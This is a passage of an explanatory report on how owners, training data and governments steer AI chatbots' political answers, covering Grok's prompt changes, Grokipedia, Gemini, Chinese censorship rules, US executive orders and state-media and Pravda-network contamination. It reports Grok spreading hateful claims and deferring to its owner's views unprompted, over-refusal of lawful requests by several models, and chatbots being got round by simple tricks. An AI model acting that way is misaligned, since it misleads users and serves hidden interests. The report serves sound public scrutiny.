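In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it display its reasoning, which mentioned an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin said the colleague had meant to help, Musk wasn't involved, and xAI had removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

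On 14 May, Grok started answering questions about baseball, taxes and a picture of a dog with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized extermination. Musk and Trump were promoting this claim at the time. New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the replies the same day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

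xAI's explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), was that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorized and said that it had circumvented the usual review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI restored the old prompt, promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its prompts. It didn't say what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

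Both instructions were clearly deliberate, but it is less clear who wanted them. One protected Musk's reputation and the other promoted a claim he believed, which is consistent with an order from above but also with employees trying to please their boss. In either case, very few people were needed to change what Grok told X's users.

### Answers that Musk promised to fix

In June 2025 Grok told a user that more political violence had come from the right than from the left since 2016. According to Gold in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*, Musk called this a "major fail" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although it had cited government data. Within three days he promised an update that would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked X users for "divisive facts" to help train Grok.

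On another occasion, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would fix that by morning. Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's main worries, according to WUSF (2025).

The New York Times measured the wider change in Grok's answers, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The Times reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok using xAI's past system prompts, and asked each version the same 41 political questions. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok named the left.

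By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. That suggests the prompts caused most of the slant that X's users saw.

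This is the clearest case of an owner steering a chatbot, because Musk announced what he wanted, his company rewrote the chatbot's instructions, and many answers moved in that direction. Other answers moved the opposite way, which shows that adding or changing a few sentences in a prompt can be an imprecise way to steer a chatbot.

### Two accidents in one week

Late on 7 July 2025, a software update accidentally gave the Grok account on X old instructions. These told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames.

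The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies. The company then tested the instructions to find which ones had caused the problem, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It concluded that those instructions had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. xAI apologized, removed the old code and published the new prompt. Probably no one at xAI wanted this result, though the instruction about political correctness fits what Musk had been asking for.

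The same week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The steps it displayed included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

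Grok would repeat its system prompt to anyone who asked, and Willison found nothing about Musk in it. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked for Musk's views when asked for its own. When asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok ran ordinary searches and gave a long comparison of both sides.

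xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If the explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner without anyone telling it to. Users found out only because Grok showed its searches.

### An encyclopedia and a feed

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised to publish nothing but the truth. Paoli (2025) reports that Fortune asked xAI for comment and received "Legacy Media lies", which seemed to be an automatic reply.

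*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles with Wikipedia's. More than half were openly adapted from Wikipedia and stayed close to its text. The others differed more, and 11.7% of them cited a source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia as a whole cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times. Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects differed from Wikipedia's more than most.

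For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie asked four AI models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. On average, the models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles to be biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia leaned towards politicians from parties that support gay rights, but its lean was weaker than Grokipedia's.

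No human raters checked these judgments, and the models' standards differed widely, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. But all four found more bias in Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) later compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians and found that Grokipedia moved Republicans' biographies to the right, on average, and didn't shift Democrats'. Describing a Republican as more conservative is not necessarily a compliment, so this doesn't show that Grokipedia favors the party.

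Musk clearly wanted an encyclopedia without what he sees as Wikipedia's left-wing slant. Outsiders haven't seen the instructions Grok followed, so they don't know whether anyone told it to favor particular politicians. Grokipedia has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, but AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its slant can reach people who use other companies' chatbots.

xAI doesn't seem to have made the project a priority. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) describes how updates stopped for months. Grok has since started reviewing articles again, according to Монахова, in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

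Musk may also have used X's feed to promote himself. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that he was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had more views than his own. According to Platformer, about 80 people worked on the problem, and engineers changed the ranking software to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had been boosted above normal levels.

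In 2024 Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after 13 July, a larger rise than for other prominent accounts. But on that day Trump survived an assassination attempt and received Musk's endorsement, so people may have become more interested in Musk's posts. Neither this study nor the experiment with X's feed that found a shift towards conservative views could establish what Musk intended.

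### Google's image generator

Most, but not all, of the known cases involve Musk's companies. In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for pictures of America's founding fathers had similar results. Users posted the images on X, and within days Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It restored the feature for some users that August.

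Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive then in charge of search, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where such a range made no sense. Raghavan said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

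Google chose to show diversity in its pictures, and critics saw that choice as evidence of progressive politics at the company. The historical errors were an embarrassing side effect. The episode is weaker evidence of political steering than xAI's changes to Grok, because Google was trying to prevent stereotyped pictures, not to win an argument. But it shows that a company's values can alter what hundreds of millions of people might see, even when nobody there is thinking about an election.

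### Why many models lean left

Most tests of AI models find that they lean left of center. In a study described by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too. The Washington Post later found that every chatbot it tested leaned left, including Grok, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

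How far a model appears to lean politically depends on the test. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models were left of center on abstract political questionnaires. When asked to vote in real Swiss referendums, they were centrist and tended to favor the status quo. Grok and a model from the French company Mistral voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, whichever political side had made them.

Results for Grok are especially inconsistent. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the Stanford study's researchers, reports that people rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Around that time, the Times found that Grok's answers on X were moving right. The two findings may be compatible, because researchers often test a model without the prompts used on X.

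The left-wing lean probably comes mostly from training, through the surplus of left-leaning text that Ceron and colleagues found and perhaps the views of the people who rate answers. Musk's difficulties also suggest that owners don't simply choose it. He wanted a less left-wing chatbot and owned the company that made it, but new prompts didn't move its answers on many social issues. A company content with the lean would have less reason to try to change it, though, and outsiders can't easily tell a failed attempt from a half-hearted one.

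### Forced to choose a candidate

In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a research studio called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, from xAI (now SpaceX's AI division), whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo told each model to name one candidate and not to hedge. Both could search the web, and each answered three times per race. The counts below come from 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, with the smaller categories calculated by subtraction.

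| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

GPT picked the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 66%. News reports gave higher figures, 97% and 92%, which count only answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties.

Forcing a choice also makes a slight preference look like a strong one. A model that always rates the Democrat slightly higher will pick the Democrat every time, and so will one that always rates the Democrat far higher. Still, each model's preference usually held even where the other party dominated. GPT favored the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok favored the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

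The two models drew on different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

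Convovo then turned off web search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok now refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. In an initial trial of 30 races, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's preference is built into the model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

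The conclusion about GPT is well supported, but the one about Grok is less certain because the test removed the search and added the names and parties at the same time. Either change could have caused the refusals. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. These might be instructions about politics or something routine.

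Grok's preference for Republicans may well be deliberate. Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in these elections, and he has promoted Grok as the least "politically correct" chatbot, as Fox News reported. But there is no evidence that anyone told it to recommend Republican candidates. GPT's preference for Democrats resembles the lean that researchers find in many models, so training is enough to explain it.

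OpenAI objected that Convovo had used an interface for software developers and demanded a recommendation, which isn't how people use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. The objection is a fair response to the worry that ChatGPT tells millions of people how to vote, but it is less reassuring about products that other companies build on the same models. Parikh also got the apps to answer with simple tricks, and their choices mostly matched the earlier ones. The same preferences might influence less direct answers, such as which issues matter most in an election, but Convovo didn't test that.

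### Would anyone notice a subtler change?

People caught xAI quickly. Reporters documented Grok's "white genocide" replies within a day, its Hitler posts were public as soon as it wrote them, and users noticed its searches for Musk's opinions within two days of Grok 4's release. These cases don't guarantee that an owner who meddles will always be caught and have to apologize.

But each of these changes had a feature that gave it away. Grok talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball, praised Hitler in public and displayed the searches it was running. An instruction to describe one senator's critics as slightly less credible would produce no such obvious signs. No one can infer from the known cases how many others went undetected.

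Subtle steering may be uncommon, for two reasons. Retraining a model usually takes more people than rewriting its prompt, so retraining is harder to keep secret. Hidden arguments also had little effect in the eight-week experiment, so an owner might gain less from subtle steering than from an open campaign. This makes large secret programs less likely but doesn't rule out small ones.

xAI may have made one of these quieter changes. After the company removed the February instruction protecting Musk and Trump, Grok's answers about them stayed softer than they had been before the instruction. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer described the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suggested the company might have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. A new mix of web pages in Grok's searches could also explain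 the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

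## How do governments shape what AI systems say?

Governments can change a chatbot's answers without owning it. China tells companies what their chatbots must not say and requires them to test for it. The US government has pressured AI companies through purchases, export controls and military contracts, though only some of that pressure concerns what chatbots say. State media can also influence foreign chatbots, because training data includes news articles that governments wrote or approved.

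### China's rules for chatbots

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official principles that range from patriotism to the rule of law. Their services must not produce content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. The measures also prohibit ethnic hatred, obscenity and discrimination, which many democracies restrict too. But they protect the government from criticism as well, and their terms are so broad that an accurate account of a scandal could count as harming the country's image.

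A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop the chatbot from producing it, correct the model, for instance by retraining it, and report the problem. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and the company can be prosecuted if it has committed a crime. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

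The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November, turns these principles into numbers. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to infringement of copyright, and describes what a company should prepare in order to test for them:

| Material | Minimum size | Updated at least |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for testing the chatbot's answers | 2,000 | monthly |
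| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 500 | monthly |
| Questions the chatbot must not refuse | 500 | monthly |
| Keywords that signal a risk | 10,000 | weekly |

At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard also bars companies from pretraining on a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". A foreign newspaper that often criticizes the Communist Party might fail this test.

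The questions that a chatbot must not refuse have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The chatbot therefore has to answer many political questions in ways that are acceptable to the government, and a company can't comply by making it refuse to discuss politics.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report with much larger numbers. According to that report, the internet regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Both sets of numbers may be right, since the standard gives only minimums and regulators can ask for more. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, but the Georgetown University center that translated it doubts that the government can enforce the strictest parts,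 because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The Chinese government provides material for AI systems as well as prohibiting some content. According to Ball and Hackemann, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. In 2024 the internet regulator revealed plans for a chatbot whose guidelines include President Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

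### Organizing people and criticizing the government

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested which political requests Chinese models refuse. They wrote 216 requests from the point of view of an ordinary citizen, all concerning lawful, peaceful activity. Some asked for help expressing a political opinion, and others for help organizing people, for example to sign a petition. Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

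They gave the requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) and four American ones (two from OpenAI, one each from Anthropic and Google).

| Type of request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing people, all places | 59.7% | 15.0% |
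| Expressing an opinion, all places | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it gave no plan and pointed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise the same, so general caution can't explain the difference.

The Chinese models even refused to help organize people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than they refused to help criticize it (41.7%). Research on Chinese social media in the 2010s found that human censors had similar priorities. They left up a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organize, whether for or against the government. Political scientists argue that the national government tolerates complaints because it can learn from them, for example about a corrupt mayor, but prevents even supportive gatherings because the same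 people could later gather against it.

The models are less selective than that theory predicts, since they also refused about two-fifths of the requests that only criticized a government. But when asked to label requests, three of the four models correctly classified such criticism as opinion rather than organizing 95% of the time. The fourth sometimes refused to label them. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may be refusing more than they need to as a precaution, because they can be punished for a forbidden answer but usually not for an unnecessary refusal. If so, the government gets stricter censorship than before but learns less about what people are unhappy about.

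The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese. The models were still much more likely to refuse to help people organize, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. The gap shrank partly because the models often avoided the request without openly refusing. They recommended official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would miss these replies.

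The experiment can't show that Chinese law caused either pattern. The American models had weaker versions of both, perhaps because helping someone organize in Beijing could endanger them. Training text and general safety training may also contribute. But the law requires extra checks on services with the "capacity for social mobilization", and the Chinese models refused requests about organizing most often, so the two are probably related.

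### Refusals and omissions

Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) looked for omissions as well as refusals. It used a collection of about 156,000 answers from 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The collection covered 2,371 people and the six official languages of the United Nations.

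The researchers sorted refusals into error messages, identical prewritten replies and refusals that the model had composed itself. The first two suggest a separate filter, and the third suggests post-training. Finding omissions was harder because someone has to decide what an answer should contain. They used the other models' answers as a guide. For instance, if at least 80% of the models accused a politician of a particular crime, they counted it as an omission when a model described the politician without mentioning that crime. They did the same with praise.

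Only 3.3% of answers were refusals, but they weren't evenly spread. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about Chinese people. DeepSeek wouldn't discuss Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about Russians, and they refused very often in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its usual safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other rich countries, so refusing to discuss a country's own politicians isn't unique to models from authoritarian countries.

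Baidu's chatbot, Wenxiaoyan, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information. An audit that counted only refusals would have made it look like one of the more open Chinese models.

The results on omissions are much weaker than those on refusals. The models agreed on an accusation of a crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese figures, which is too few to compare models reliably. Most of the models were Western, so a Chinese model could be marked down just for disagreeing with Western ones. Some models, including Claude, also left out more because their answers were shorter. All the models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models people use now.

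Besides omitting information and refusing to answer, models can repeat state propaganda. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from media linked to the Chinese state. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. This figure includes refusals to answer, which count as failures to correct the claim.

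*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in Chinese and English on ten questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed every one. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, concluded that Chinese companies had deliberately aimed propaganda at English speakers.

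Ten questions are far too few to support that conclusion. A simpler explanation for DeepSeek's better score in Chinese is that Ko's questions may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese text, because they used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China. The scoring also required a model to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, so a model that neutrally described both governments' positions might fail.

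Governments outside China also want to guide AI models. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's political line, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. The Russian state owns most of Sberbank, the bank that makes GigaChat, so the government has some control over the model even without a special law. Outsiders have tested these models much less than the Chinese ones.

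### Pressure from the US government

The United States has no law that tells chatbots which political opinions to avoid, and the First Amendment would probably rule one out. But the government can influence chatbots as a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should be truthful, which includes admitting when evidence is uncertain. It should also be neutral, which means its developer may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

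The government argues that officials and taxpayers need accurate answers, and that some developers have put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, as Google's Gemini did in 2024. The order also says that the government should be hesitant to regulate the models companies sell to private customers. Companies can show that they comply by disclosing information such as system prompts and test results, and don't normally have to hand over a model's weights. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts, request basic documentation about each model and give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

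Critics object that the order defines neutrality in a partisan way. It condemns ideology in general, but its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause mostly associated with the left. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order and warned that it gave them a financial reason to avoid answers that might upset the administration. A company could make a separate model for the government, but selling everyone the same one is cheaper, so a change made to win a federal contract could also reach the public.

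Both sides have a point. Any buyer may decide what it wants to buy, and requiring companies to disclose their system prompts would help outsiders detect slant, whoever ordered it. But the government also regulates these companies, and officials who dislike an answer can call it biased. The order is far milder than China's rules, because a company that ignores it loses only federal business. It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any answers, because companies such as Anthropic were already training their models to be more even-handed. A model that became more neutral after July 2025 might have done so anyway.

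The government acted more forcefully in 2026, but its actions concerned the release of models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published that October, describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a license. Yet also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Critics say companies now need permission in practice, a view reflected in Lawfare's title.

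A government can have good reasons to examine a powerful model before its release, for instance if the model could help people attack computer networks. Delaying a model doesn't change what it says about abortion or the president. But an official who can delay a release could also ask for friendlier answers, and a company with billions of dollars at stake might agree. There is no public evidence that this has happened. However, outsiders have little to check, because the administration was refusing in November to release information about how the arrangement works, according to The Information.

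The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected these limits, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of defense work. The government's lawyers argued that a company able to influence its model after delivery could endanger the forces that rely on it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this argument, two to one. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

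The government has a real concern, since a developer that can change a model's behavior has control over it. Critics reply that the Pentagon could have bought from another company without punishing this one. The case doesn't show officials trying to change what Claude tells the public, but it could make other companies more careful about offending the government, and that caution might extend to their chatbots' answers about politicians.

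### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a chatbot without contacting the company that makes it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace how this happens. The first five concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

The first study searched for state-approved text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. The researchers had about 530,000 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government, and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX by counting the five-word sequences that two documents shared. In simplified form:

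similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the first document × sequences in the second)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two articles with 400 sequences each, for example, would need to share at least 80. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

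Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked every official Chinese website would still train its model on most of this text.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-approved articles, gave models the first ten words of each and checked whether they could supply the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for ordinary phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, but not that the phrases changed the opinions the models express.

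The third study tested that directly. The researchers gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra pretraining on articles scripted by the government. They then asked it questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's. After only 6,400 articles, the new answers were more favorable to the government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text had made no difference.

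When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made answers more favorable, but by less, and that model still answered that China is an autocracy. The government's wording therefore had an effect beyond that of additional Chinese text.

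The 80% figure shows how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. Llama 2's original training also included little Chinese text, and the new articles were added at the end. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that models are more easily influenced by the documents they were trained on most recently. The same 6,400 articles would probably have much less effect if a company mixed them into billions of other pages.

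The fourth study asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, on the theory that a question in Chinese makes a model rely more on Chinese text. Research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they chose the answers to the Chinese and English questions about equally often. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

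The last study looked for the pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland. The researchers asked models about 134 political questions for each country, in the local language and in English, and had another AI model judge which answer was more favorable to the country's government. Answers in the local language tended to be more favorable than answers in English in countries where the press was less free. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

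Two people can use the same American chatbot and get different pictures of the same government, depending on the language they use. Someone in Turkmenistan who asks in Turkmen may get an answer based partly on what the government lets newspapers print, while a neighbor who can ask in English is more likely to get an answer that criticizes the government.

### How strong is the evidence?

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study proves their case. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without propaganda. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways. The researchers also couldn't compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They argue that their explanation fits all six results, while each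 alternative fits only one or two.

That is persuasive, especially because changing the training text in the third study changed the answers. It is less clear how much of the difference between languages comes from articles the government wrote and how much from censorship, which keeps critical articles out of the training text. The result is the same for the user, but a developer could filter out the government's articles far more easily than replace the missing ones.

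The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated them on newer ones. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that across 38 countries, answers in a country's own language tended to be more favorable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). *Model Audit*, part of the same project, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English.

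DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the smaller gaps between languages, with the Chinese answer more favorable to the Chinese government in 59% of comparisons. But that was because its English answers were already strongly favorable. A test that only compares languages would make the most pro-government model in the group look fairly balanced.

Newer models also completed far more of the state-approved phrases from memory. Part of that increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting.

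The new tests left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which the original study had included. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions about other countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek refused the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers give an incomplete picture of how it treats governments. AI models also did all the judging this time, and they may share some of the biases they were judging.

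The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately influenced AI models this way. China's newspapers print government scripts to persuade Chinese readers, and the influence on chatbots appears to be a side effect. But now that governments know about it, they have a reason to produce more such text and keep it free to read. A company could hide the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English first, but everyone would then get the slant of the English text.

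### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material from state media and social media accounts in dozens of languages. The sites published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but have few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that the sites were meant for the software that collects text for AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, said in early 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

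In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It had tested each chatbot on 15 claims, asking about each claim in a neutral question, a leading question and a request worded as if from someone trying to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to the network's articles.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion. They asked four chatbots their own questions and found that only 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda websites. Most of these answers were to questions on which reliable sources had published little or nothing. They concluded that the chatbots used this material mostly because reliable information was missing, and they saw little sign of successful manipulation.

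Suppose someone asks about a rumor that a minor Ukrainian official has bought a villa. If no reputable newspaper has investigated it, a search may find only Pravda's version. A search for who started the war in Ukraine will find thousands of better sources. Millions of propaganda articles would therefore matter quite a lot on obscure subjects, though very little on famous ones.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already spreading, and two-thirds of its questions leaned towards the false answer or asked for help spreading it. That is a reasonable test of whether propaganda can get into chatbots' answers, but it overstates how often ordinary users would see it. The lower figures are probably closer to everyday use, though they come from only four chatbots. The gap explanation also doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation by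 the network, because someone who invents a rumor creates a subject that no reliable source has covered yet, and can fill the gap before journalists respond.

Neither study shows that the network changed what the models learned in training. A link to a recent article suggests that the chatbot found the article by searching the web. A company can block a website from those searches far more easily than it can remove something a model has learned.

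A later test looked at Russian state media in general, not only the network. For *Talking Points* (October 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The rate was roughly one in ten for neutral questions and one in four for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian material. The results suggest that users who already lean towards Russia's view are more likely to be shown these sources. However, a citation isn't an endorsement, and an answer about Russia's official position may need to cite the Russian government.

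*AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, notes that many major Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' software, because most of those companies don't pay them. State media sites are free and don't block the software, which is partly why chatbots looking for pages that people can open often send users to them. Newspapers have good reasons to protect their work, but when they block chatbots, state media face less competition in the answers.

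## Could control over information help someone take or keep political power?

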